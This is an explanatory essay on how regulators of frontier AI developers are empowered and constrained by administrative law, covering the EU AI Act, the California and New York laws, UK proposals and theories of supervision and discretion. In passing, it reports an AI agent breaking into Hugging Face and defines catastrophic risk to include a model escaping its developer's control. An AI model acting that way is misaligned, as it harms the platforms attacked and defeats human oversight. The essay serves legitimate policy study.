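# Institutional design and legal constraints for regulators of frontier AI developers

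## What do regulators of frontier AI developers do, and what law binds them?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Public oversight of these companies is new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. The public bodies that enforce these laws must also obey much older law on how officials may use power.

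*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for singling out frontier AI developers for regulation. Its two dozen authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons: a model can have unexpected dangerous capabilities, a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and models spread quickly. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

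### Five powers

A regulator can do five things to a developer: demand information, set rules, license, order changes and punish.

Regulators need information first, because they cannot sensibly use their other powers without knowing what a company is doing. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

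A regulator sets rules where a legislature has left it details to fill in. New York's office may do this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that California gave its own agency no comparably broad power.

A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them, but neither the EU nor any of the three states requires one. New York comes closest, barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not decide whether the model is safe enough.

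Regulators direct orders and penalties at individual companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models (the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks), order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes an "emergency order" with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, or even its internal use, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

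A public body can also do useful work without any of these powers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test the most capable models before release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

### The law on the regulator

Two sets of law apply whenever a regulator uses one of its powers. Statutes such as the RAISE Act set the company's duties, and administrative law governs how public bodies get their powers, use them and answer for them. The subject here is administrative law. Compliance guides such as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* cover the company's duties, including who must register, what to publish and when the 72-hour period starts.

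It makes four basic demands, and New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can illustrate all of them. DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and gets its powers from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form.

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature has given it. DIGIT can insist on an incident report because the RAISE Act requires one. The Act does not let DIGIT order a developer to withdraw a model, so even after an alarming report, such an order would need another legal basis. The need for statutory authority is also at issue in a current federal dispute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy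 Information Center, a privacy group, responded that the Commission has no authority to displace state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a framework and this proposed statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws, "none of them a statute".

The core of **fair procedure** is the right to be heard, which means a company must be able to learn the case against it and respond before an official decides against it. For example, DIGIT may charge a developer $1,000 a day for leaving false information in its disclosure statement, but only "after notice and hearing".

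A regulator needs reasons and evidence to support its rules. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to consider further reporting requirements to the extent that it "determines that doing so will facilitate safety and transparency". If DIGIT required developers to explain what they had changed after each incident, it would need evidence for that determination, such as a series of incident reports with too little detail to learn from. The evidence and reasons that an agency had before it are called the administrative record, and even a sensible rule is legally vulnerable if nothing in the record supports it.

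A developer that thinks DIGIT fined it unlawfully can ask a New York court to review the decision, normally through an Article 78 proceeding. The judge considers whether the office had the power to impose the fine, followed the procedure and had evidence for its findings, but does not decide the case afresh or choose the penalty.

EU law imposes similar requirements. The Commission may use only the powers that the treaties and EU legislation give it, it must hear a party and give reasons before deciding against that party, and the EU courts can annul its acts.

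### Who holds which powers in December 2026

| Body | Legal basis | Powers over frontier developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act | Investigate, order corrective measures, fine | Soares |
| US federal bodies | No dedicated frontier AI statute; bills pending | None specific to frontier developers | Crowell & Moring |
| California: Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Receive incident reports; seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Morrison Foerster |
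| New York: DIGIT, Attorney General | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Receive reports, register developers, make rules; seek penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus independent audits | The Paypers |
| UK: AI Security Institute | No statutory powers over developers | Test models by agreement | Society for Computers & Law |

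The Commission has the strongest position. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Developers of the most capable of these models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties to evaluate them and assess their risks.

US federal law is the least settled. Federal officials restricted one developer, Anthropic, in 2026 without an AI statute, and Congress is still arguing about what a statute should contain. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan, a Democrat, is now rewriting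 it so that stricter state laws survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but they face a Republican president. The wording matters a good deal for New York, since the original text covers much of what DIGIT exists to do.

### New York's office

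Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the agreed amendments, which cut the maximum penalties by 90% and brought the law close to California's.

The Act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it deploys one and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with DIGIT, and send DIGIT a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also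 involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definitions are narrow. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not trigger that clause. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, but the section on the Attorney General's penalties mentions only large ones.

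DIGIT collects the reports, writes rules and enforces registration, while the Attorney General is responsible for seeking the larger penalties in court. *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the unit she created in November 2026 to lead that enforcement. Large developers pay DIGIT's running costs in proportionate shares. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, did not start until September, although WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* mentions other financial department staff already working on the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks.

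### The United Kingdom

Britain has technical expertise in frontier AI but no frontier AI regulator. In December 2024 the government was preparing a frontier AI bill. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield et al., 2024) proposed making the AI Safety Institute (AISI) an arm's-length body and left open whether there should also be a separate regulator.

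Nearly two years later, a House of Commons committee was still asking for a bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists several gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

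In October, the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also announced a security package that month that included what Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, called "tweaks to legislation". Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) previewed his remarks for a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, which included the phrase "huge risks" but no promise of a bill.

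### Why the job is hard

Any regulator in this field knows less than the firms it oversees. The Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, while independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Limited staffing makes this worse. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, 34 of them working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If Anderljung and colleagues are right that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, even a regulator with all of a company's information could miss them.

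Legislation is also slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026. Days before that power began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. New York's law will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. Its threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computing power only as an initial way to identify frontier models, and warned that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. The statute sets the threshold, and it is not clear that DIGIT's power to make rules that "implement" the law lets it change that number.

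A regulator can do harm by acting too soon or too late. Stopping a harmless model deprives people of any good it would have done, and the company of its investment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If a regulator waits too long, its orders may have no effect, because no one can reliably recall certain models once copies are widespread. A hearing and a written record protect a developer from a mistaken official, but they take time, and in an emergency the official may have to act before the evidence is in.

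## Should law mainly restrain a regulator or help it act?

Administrative lawyers have long disagreed about whether the greater danger is that a regulator will act wrongly or that it will act too late. The two views lead to quite different designs for a regulator.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next week. Evaluators gave the model ten attempts at a hazardous task, taking over a simulated company network without human help, and it succeeded in three. The regulator is considering a 30-day delay, which its statute allows if there are "reasonable grounds" to fear a catastrophe. (New York's DIGIT has no power to delay a release, though the Commons committee wants a British regulator to have it.) The developer replies that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result proves little about real ones.

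Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If each attempt takes four hours and five can run at once, the evaluators could add 90 more in three days. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%. Answering the developer's objection would take longer, because someone would first have to build a network with defenders.

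### Red light and green light

Harlow and Rawlings named two traditions of administrative law after traffic lights in *Law and Administration*, a British textbook first published in 1984. Red-light theorists think administrative law exists mainly to control the state. The tradition owes much to A. V. Dicey, a Victorian constitutional writer who tended to equate official discretion with abuse of power. William Wade, who wrote a leading textbook in the same tradition, described "constant warfare between government and governed". He did not assume that officials were wicked, since a department can also abuse its power by misunderstanding its legal position. Red-light theorists rely above all on judges. *Judicial Review and the ‘Control of Government’* notes that Wade treated Britain's parliamentary ombudsman as only a "valuable adjunct" to the system.

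Green-light theorists saw strong government as a good thing. Pensions, schools and town planning all need legal machinery, and in the 1930s Ivor Jennings thought lawyers should help design it instead of complaining that the state was doing too much. He wanted it to be efficient and to treat individuals justly. On this view, politicians and the administration itself mostly control officials, and courts play a smaller part.

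In the invented case, a red-light lawyer would want limits on the regulator set well before the test. They would want the statute to specify what kind of result permits a delay, and the regulator to publish its test method, so that a developer knows in advance how it will be judged. After the test, the regulator should show the developer the evidence and let it respond, and someone who didn't run the test should make the decision. A judge should be available within days of the order and have the power to cancel it.

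A green-light lawyer would focus on hiring people who can build a good test and would give them broad power to act on what they find. These evaluators would discuss the result with the developer's engineers and decide within a day or two. Later, the regulator would explain the delay to the legislature, check whether the extra month had revealed anything, and improve the test.

The two lawyers would disagree about the words "reasonable grounds". The red-light lawyer would think they give the regulator almost unlimited discretion, while the green-light lawyer would think they are the only wording that lets experts respond to a result nobody predicted.

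Politics also affects the argument. Harlow and Rawlings quote Sir Cecil Carr's 1941 observation that people who dislike giving officials a power often dislike the policy behind it. It is worth asking opponents of the 30-day power whether any procedure would make it acceptable to them, and supporters should have to say whether they would also give it to a government they distrust.

Harlow and Rawlings regard both restraining officials (red light) and helping them act (green light) as essential functions of administrative law, and they accept that political control needs legal control to back it up. The reforms that followed Australia's Kerr Committee mixed the two. They greatly expanded people's ability to challenge officials, but AUSPUBLAW's *Seeing the new administrative law in a green light* (2021) reads them as partly green-light. They included a tribunal that could remake a decision on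 its merits. In the invented case, such a tribunal could cut the delay from 30 days to ten, whereas a court on ordinary judicial review would usually have to cancel the order or leave it alone.

### Rules, experts or a trial

Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, asked a narrower question in his 1983 book on disability benefits, which was what features of a decision process give people grounds to accept its decisions. Halliday and Scott explain in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* that he found three answers among the critics of the benefits programme.

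In Mashaw's model of "bureaucratic rationality", legislators have already made the value choices, so officials should apply them accurately, consistently and cheaply, under clear rules that leave little to personal judgment. Under "professional treatment", as in medicine, an expert considers one person's situation, makes a judgment, and revises it if the situation changes. Under "moral judgment", as in a trial, the decision depends on contested values such as responsibility as well as on facts, so each side must have a full and equal chance to argue.

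Mashaw found all three attractive but thought that each tends to push out the others in practice. The invented case illustrates why. A believer in bureaucratic rationality would want a fixed trigger, such as an automatic delay after three successes in ten attempts, which looks fair because it treats all developers alike. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would avoid the delay 38% of the time by luck, and 62% of the time if its developer secretly ran the test twice and reported the lower score.

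An experienced evaluator would rather examine each attempt. Three successes by different methods are more worrying than three from the same lucky guess, and seven failures at the last step are more worrying than seven at the first. This is a better way to understand the model, but it makes the regulator much harder for a developer to predict. A trial would force the evaluator to defend the judgment against a well-prepared opponent, and could easily last longer than the delay.

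Mashaw's models also raise a problem about who takes part. Daly's *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* reports a complaint by Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien that the models revolve around the "individual user". That focus is reasonable in a benefits case, because the claimant usually has the most at stake. When a regulator reviews an AI model before release, the developer is in the claimant's position and most of the people at risk are not involved. The professional treatment model also fits awkwardly, since the "patient" would have to be the public and not the company under examination.

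Later scholars have added to Mashaw's list. Robert Kagan sorts decision systems by how formal they are and whether they work through hierarchy or participation. Halliday and Scott note that Mashaw's scheme has no informal, participatory model, which Kagan supplies with mediation and negotiation. Under this model, the regulator could phone the developer and ask it to wait a month, which would resemble the way Britain's AISI already works. That would be quick, but outsiders would have nothing to examine, and the regulator would have no recourse if the developer refused.

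Michael Adler added to Mashaw's models others based on management targets, consumer satisfaction and market competition. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* objects that Adler's additions mostly concern how an organisation manages itself and handles complaints. It accepts that Mashaw's models are less useful for those tasks, but still considers them hard to improve on for analysing an official's initial decision.

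### Lean, honest or robust

The costs of running a regulator play only a small part in most of these theories. Christopher Hood gave them more attention in *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (1991). He was answering the claim that one businesslike style of management could serve any public body and any political goal. He divided administrative values into three families, which he labelled sigma, theta and lambda.

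Sigma values concern economy, which means using no more money and time than the task needs. Theta values concern honesty and fairness, and failure means bias, abuse of office or capture by an interest group. Hood counted notice and comment among the classic expressions of theta values. Lambda values concern resilience, and failure means catastrophe. A resilient organisation keeps back-up systems, has staff to spare in a crisis, and lets people admit mistakes.

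The table applies Mashaw's models and Hood's values to the invented case.

| Approach | Before the test | When deciding | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality (Mashaw) | Publish a fixed trigger and test method | Check the result against the trigger | Check past decisions for consistency |
| Professional treatment (Mashaw) | Recruit experienced evaluators | Examine each of the ten attempts | Shorten or extend the delay as findings arrive |
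| Moral judgment (Mashaw) | Decide who may argue, including people at risk | Hear both sides on risk and fairness | Issue a reasoned ruling |
| Economy (Hood) | Reuse the developer's own tests | Choose the shortest useful delay | Compare its cost with what it revealed |
| Fairness (Hood) | Keep out evaluators with a financial interest | Disclose the evidence and hear the developer | Publish reasons and allow an appeal |
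| Resilience (Hood) | Pay for a second laboratory | Have the second team repeat the test | Study errors without punishing those who report them |

Hood suggested, as a hypothesis he did not test, that one organisational design can often satisfy two of his families of values, but rarely all three. The second laboratory illustrates this conflict. It provides insurance for those who prize resilience, but it might sit idle for most of the year, which anyone who prizes economy would consider wasteful.

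Hood also drew on research into disasters to argue that a resilient organisation should avoid relying on measured outputs, because doing so gives people a reason to supply misleading information. An automatic delay after three successes would create this problem, since a developer that feared the delay could run fewer or easier tests. The regulator would do better to inspect how the developer tests its models and reward it for finding problems.

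Lean staffing seems to be the first value that a body meant to prevent catastrophes should give up. The AI Office has 38 safety staff, which leaves little room for a second team to check the first team's work.

### Five tests for a regulator

In their textbook *Understanding Regulation*, Robert Baldwin, Martin Cave and Martin Lodge judge a regulator's claim to public support by its legislative mandate, accountability, due process, expertise and efficiency.

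Before it acts, the regulator in the invented case needs a statute that covers the delay (mandate) and staff who understand what ten attempts can and cannot prove (expertise). While it is deciding, it must give the developer a fair chance to answer (due process). It should also ask whether a cheaper measure would work just as well, such as releasing the model on time with its hacking abilities blocked (efficiency). Afterwards, somebody must be able to question it about the decision (accountability). A delay could easily pass four of these tests and fail the fifth, and the list gives no fixed weights for deciding what to do then.

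Even the mandate test can be less decisive than it looks. Baldwin (2015) argues that producers and consumers, or large and small firms, often want different things from a regulator, and that legislation usually leaves the disagreement unresolved. A regulator therefore needs some discretion to deal with problems as they arise. A statute about "catastrophic risk" would probably cover attacks on company networks, but it would not settle whether three successes in ten are enough. A hospital with old computers may well disagree about that with a developer trying to meet a launch date.

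### Do procedures make government weaker?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues from history that the conflict between restraining regulators and helping them act has damaged American government in practice. New technology forces the state to employ experts, whose expertise then makes its decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". By capability he means a government's ability to process information, coordinate its work and carry out solutions on the scale a problem demands. Accountability includes both democratic control and legal limits on arbitrary power.

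His story starts with the railroads. In 1871 a train ran into another near Boston and killed 29 passengers, and an investigation found that the company had broken no law. Courts and legislatures also struggled to determine fair freight rates. States set up expert commissions, and in 1887 Congress created a national one, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Ten years later the Supreme Court held that Congress had never clearly given the commission the power to set rates. Congress granted that power in 1906 and 1910. Judges then mostly stopped asking whether the commission's rates were right and instead checked whether it had evidence and had followed a fair procedure.

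Caputo finds the same sequence twice more. The New Deal agencies of the 1930s ran programmes for millions of people, and Congress responded in 1946 with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Environmental and nuclear regulators then began to rely on computer models, and judges demanded fuller records and better explanations but left most of the science to the agencies. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's deliberations on an air-pollution case in 1984.

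Each round added procedures, and hardly any disappeared. Caputo's example is a recent change to the national air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. Agencies write such explanations with a future lawsuit in mind. Companies that deal with an agency regularly learn to file objections they can later use in court, while nobody files on behalf of a child with asthma. Frontier AI developers would be very good at this because they are few and rich and would face the same regulator repeatedly.

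Mashaw notes in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* that critics constantly blame judicial review that protects public participation for making agencies too slow and rigid to act, a problem known as "ossification."

However, Caputo's history supports a weaker conclusion than an unavoidable trade-off between capability and accountability. He says the two do not trade off directly but are connected by "scrutability", or how easily outsiders can understand a decision and tell who made it. He also thinks the United States has lost both in recent decades, which would leave it room to improve both. If a country had to give up one to gain the other, the loss of capability should have brought some accountability.

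The evidence for Caputo's argument is also weaker than its confident language suggests. It consists of historical episodes, which cannot show how the same agencies would have performed with less procedure. The air-quality example measures the burden of the process but not what it achieved, and there is no version of the rule made without comments to compare it with. Scholars also dispute how common ossification is. One of the articles Caputo relies on, by Richard Pierce, is a reply to researchers who had tested the idea empirically.

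The railroad history contains a partial counterexample. In 1912 the Supreme Court upheld orders requiring railroads to keep uniform accounts and file detailed reports. These records made the commission more capable by helping it understand the industry, and they gave outsiders figures to check. But the railroads had to produce the records, so the example does not prove that a regulator's own paperwork is equally useful.

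Some paperwork would be useful in the invented case. Suppose the evaluators had to write one page before any order went out, stating what counted as a success, how uncertain the result was and what the 30 days were for. That might take an afternoon. While writing it, they would probably notice that three days of further attempts could settle much of the uncertainty, and that only the network with defenders might need a month. The developer could also dispute specific claims. Its engineers might know, for example, that someone had left a password accessible in the simulated network, which would change the meaning of all three successes.

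Notice and comment on the same order would be absurd, because the comment period could outlast the delay. Reasons and records improve a decision when the person deciding sees them in time to change it. Much of what an agency writes later to protect itself in court only takes up time. It may not even produce much accountability. Harlow and Rawlings complain that British administration has become heavily rule-bound and claims to be accountable, but that its accountability is "all too often illusory".

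Most of these procedures also apply only when a regulator acts. If the regulator allowed the model's release next week, it would normally owe nobody a hearing or an explanation, even if the model later shut down a hospital. Carr, quoted by Harlow and Rawlings, reports the nineteenth-century economist Nassau Senior's view that "one can be passively wrong as well as actively wrong". A legislature could correct some of the imbalance by requiring the same one-page statement whenever the regulator sees a hazardous result and decides not to act.

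Caputo wants to escape the trap with AI tools that would make complex decisions easier to check, provided that agencies audit the tools properly. He admits that this may not work.

### Which approach for which power?

The best argument for putting restraint first is that a frontier AI regulator would deal with only a handful of companies, and its officials would know each by name. An official with a grudge could do one of them great damage through a "temporary" delay, and a company that won in court a year later would still have missed its launch. Ambiguous results, such as three in ten, would give the official an excuse. A later government, perhaps one friendly to a rival company, would inherit the same power. Federal officials restricted Anthropic in 2026 without an AI statute, so the state could plausibly single out one developer.

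People who put capacity first begin with the harm to victims. A company can usually recover from losing a month, but no judge can bring back 29 dead passengers or reliably recall a model once copies have spread. Developers also make decisions that affect millions of people without giving them a hearing, and legal limits on the regulator do not restrain that private power. Keeping a regulator weak does not make it careful either, because without good evaluators it has to guess or believe what the developer tells it.

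Neither side wins for every power, because the cost of a mistake and the cost of waiting vary so much between them.

When a regulator gathers information, the law should mainly help it act. An unnecessary demand for test logs wastes some of a developer's time and risks leaks, though the regulator can reduce that risk by limiting who sees the logs. But missing information can undermine every later decision. The regulator should therefore have broad power to demand information, and its experts should be free to ask about anything that looks odd.

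Rules bind every developer, often for years, and regulators usually have time to consult before making them. In rulemaking, Mashaw's bureaucratic rationality and Hood's fairness values work well together to support clear rules, published evidence and a real chance for outsiders to object. The effort should match the stakes, so adding a box to an incident form should require less than setting an air-quality standard.

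When a regulator punishes a developer, the law should mainly restrain it. The conduct is already over, so the public loses little while the regulator proves its case, and the developer could lose money and reputation. To fine the developer for hiding the three successes, the regulator would have to decide what the company knew and whether it behaved responsibly. Mashaw's moral judgment model suits those questions, and punishment should also require a clear offence and an independent judge, as a red-light lawyer would insist.

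Emergency orders are harder because both sides have a strong claim. A sensible compromise is to let experts act quickly, then tighten legal control with each day that passes. In the invented case, the regulator could justify a seven-day order on its one-page statement. Even at 7%, the low end of the range, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. During that week, the evaluators would spend three days on the 90 extra attempts, and the developer would get its hearing. To delay the model for the rest of the 30 days, the regulator would have to persuade someone outside the evaluation team that the network with defenders was worth waiting for.

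## How much discretion should an AI regulator have?

An official who may delay a model on "reasonable grounds" has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among several lawful decisions. Every regulator has some, but the main ways of regulating a dangerous industry differ in how much discretion they give officials and when officials can use it.

### Rules, approval and supervision

A legislature can write fixed rules, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and punish companies that break them. After a possible violation, an official uses reports, complaints and any investigation to decide whether the company broke the rule and whether to pursue it. Checking whether a report met the deadline takes almost no judgment, so companies can tell whether they are complying. But fixed rules cover only what their drafters thought of. The hypothetical model described earlier took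 over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. If its developer has filed every report on time, the developer has broken no rule and the official has nothing to decide.

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has submitted trial results and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged that they show the drug is safe and effective. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It argues that developers all build models in much the same stages, which gives a regulator natural checkpoints, and that companies that now reveal little about safety would share more to win approval. The regulator could also order recalls, since a developer may tolerate more risk than the regulator does and may gain from keeping an unsafe model on the market.

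Normally a release goes ahead if an official hesitates, but if the release needs the regulator's approval, hesitation stops it. The developer in the invented case might have to build the network with defenders at its own expense and wait until the regulator accepted the result. Requiring approval doesn't remove discretion either, because someone must still decide what counts as safe enough. A drug trial can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who didn't, but there is no agreed equivalent for measuring a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

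The timing of approval is also a problem, because a pill stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep changing their models and often use the most capable ones internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how American and European rules of 2025 dealt with internal use and found that one-time assessments miss systems that keep changing. An approval regime could add checkpoints for internal use and for each significant update, but with enough of them the official would be dealing with the company almost all the time.

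Supervision is roughly the continuing oversight of named firms by officials who can demand information and choose how to respond. An examiner who had been reading the developer's test logs might have seen the first successful attack weeks before the launch date, and could have asked for 90 more attempts while a three-day delay would still have mattered little to the developer. The examiner would also have a good chance of noticing if a developer ran the test twice and reported the lower score.

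| | Fixed rules | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official decides | Whether the company broke a rule, and whether to pursue it | Whether the evidence of safety is good enough | What to ask, how serious the answer is and how to respond |
| Information | Required reports, complaints, investigations | The company's application and test results | Internal documents, logs, meetings and interviews |
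| Timing | After a breach | Before release or at another checkpoint | Throughout development and use |
| Response to three successes in ten | None, if the developer broke no rule | Refuse until the developer resolves the doubt | Ask for more attempts, then decide |

### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as strong information powers combined with discretion. His model is the bank supervisor, who can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, review new products before release and require changes. The two elements depend on each other, because officials who may ask for anything must decide what to ask for, and learning of a danger is of little use if they cannot respond.

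Under his scheme, the legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could follow up on anything worrying and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also learn of new capabilities before the public did and hold a model back while safety-critical institutions prepared for it.

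In the law article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other approach can achieve the regulator's aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

It is difficult to show that only supervision would work. Fixed rules are hard to get right because developers know more than lawmakers and the technology changes faster than legislation. Lawsuits after a disaster may fail because a court can't establish which model an attacker used, and no company can pay for damage greater than its assets. Approval at set checkpoints can miss what happens between them. These are good reasons to doubt each approach on its own, but they don't rule out combining them. Wills's own design is a combination, with a licence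 at the start and legal penalties behind it. His argument better supports including supervision than rejecting the alternatives.

Wills acknowledges that discretion carries real dangers. Supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions, defer too much to the industry, leave companies unsure how to comply, or obstruct useful products. Their access to company secrets also makes them a target for hackers. He weighs these dangers against risks that he described in 2025 as mostly "currently speculative". Those risks look less speculative since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, although one incident is little evidence of how likely something far worse is.

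Wills would handle the uncertainty by starting gently and intervening more if the evidence gets worse. But supervisors can only do that quickly if they already hold the stronger powers, so companies would have to trust them to hold back. A legislature could instead grant the information powers first. *Radical Optionality* recommends early reporting requirements and information-gathering powers, as steps that increase a government's capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation. Charlie Bullock (2026) also looks for a path between leaving developers alone and restricting them until they can prove their models safe. But if the power to delay a release needs another statute, the regulator might not get it until a year or two after the danger appears. It seems better to include that power from the start and put tight limits on it.

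### Supervise the company or the model?

Wills suggests using computing power to decide who needs supervision. Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) disagree in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that the law should cover large developers as companies, whatever the properties of a particular model.

Their main complaint is that training computation is a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Ball and his co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan say no research has found models above this threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending longer on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below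 the threshold.

Computation is also hard to count. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a training run that failed halfway, it is not obvious whether the extra operations count. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to find a design that lets its successor stay below it. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold.

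Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using something like a company's annual spending on AI research or computing to decide whether the law applies to it. The law could then cover what the company does as well as what it releases, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

The RAISE Act already combines a computing threshold for models with a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Spending would be a better test than revenue, since a new company could spend billions on training before it sold anything. A spending test would still miss a small group that cheaply copied a leading model or stole one. A model-based trigger is therefore worth keeping as a backstop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't argue for abolishing such rules altogether.

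Regulators supervise banks as companies for a reason that doesn't apply to AI developers. In *Clinical supervision*, a speech he gave while head of Britain's bank regulator, Sam Woods (2026) explained that a bank's deposits and loans cannot sensibly be separated from the bank itself. The public therefore has an interest in the bank's own health. A thriving AI developer, however, could release a disastrous model, and a careful one could go bankrupt and hurt only its investors, staff and customers. An AI supervisor still needs to look at the company, because people there decide how to build and use models. But it should not also be responsible for keeping the company profitable, because that would give it a reason to overlook problems.

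### A team for each developer

Supervising a company closely takes people who know it well. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks). A permanent team learns how a firm makes decisions and whom to ask about them. It can also spot a change that wouldn't stand out in an annual report. Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only where there are few firms and their mistakes could be very harmful, as is currently the case in frontier AI.

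*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly proposes that the government examine developers itself and require them to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research. ARI illustrates the scheme with an imagined company, Unicorn, which has a standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners on site.

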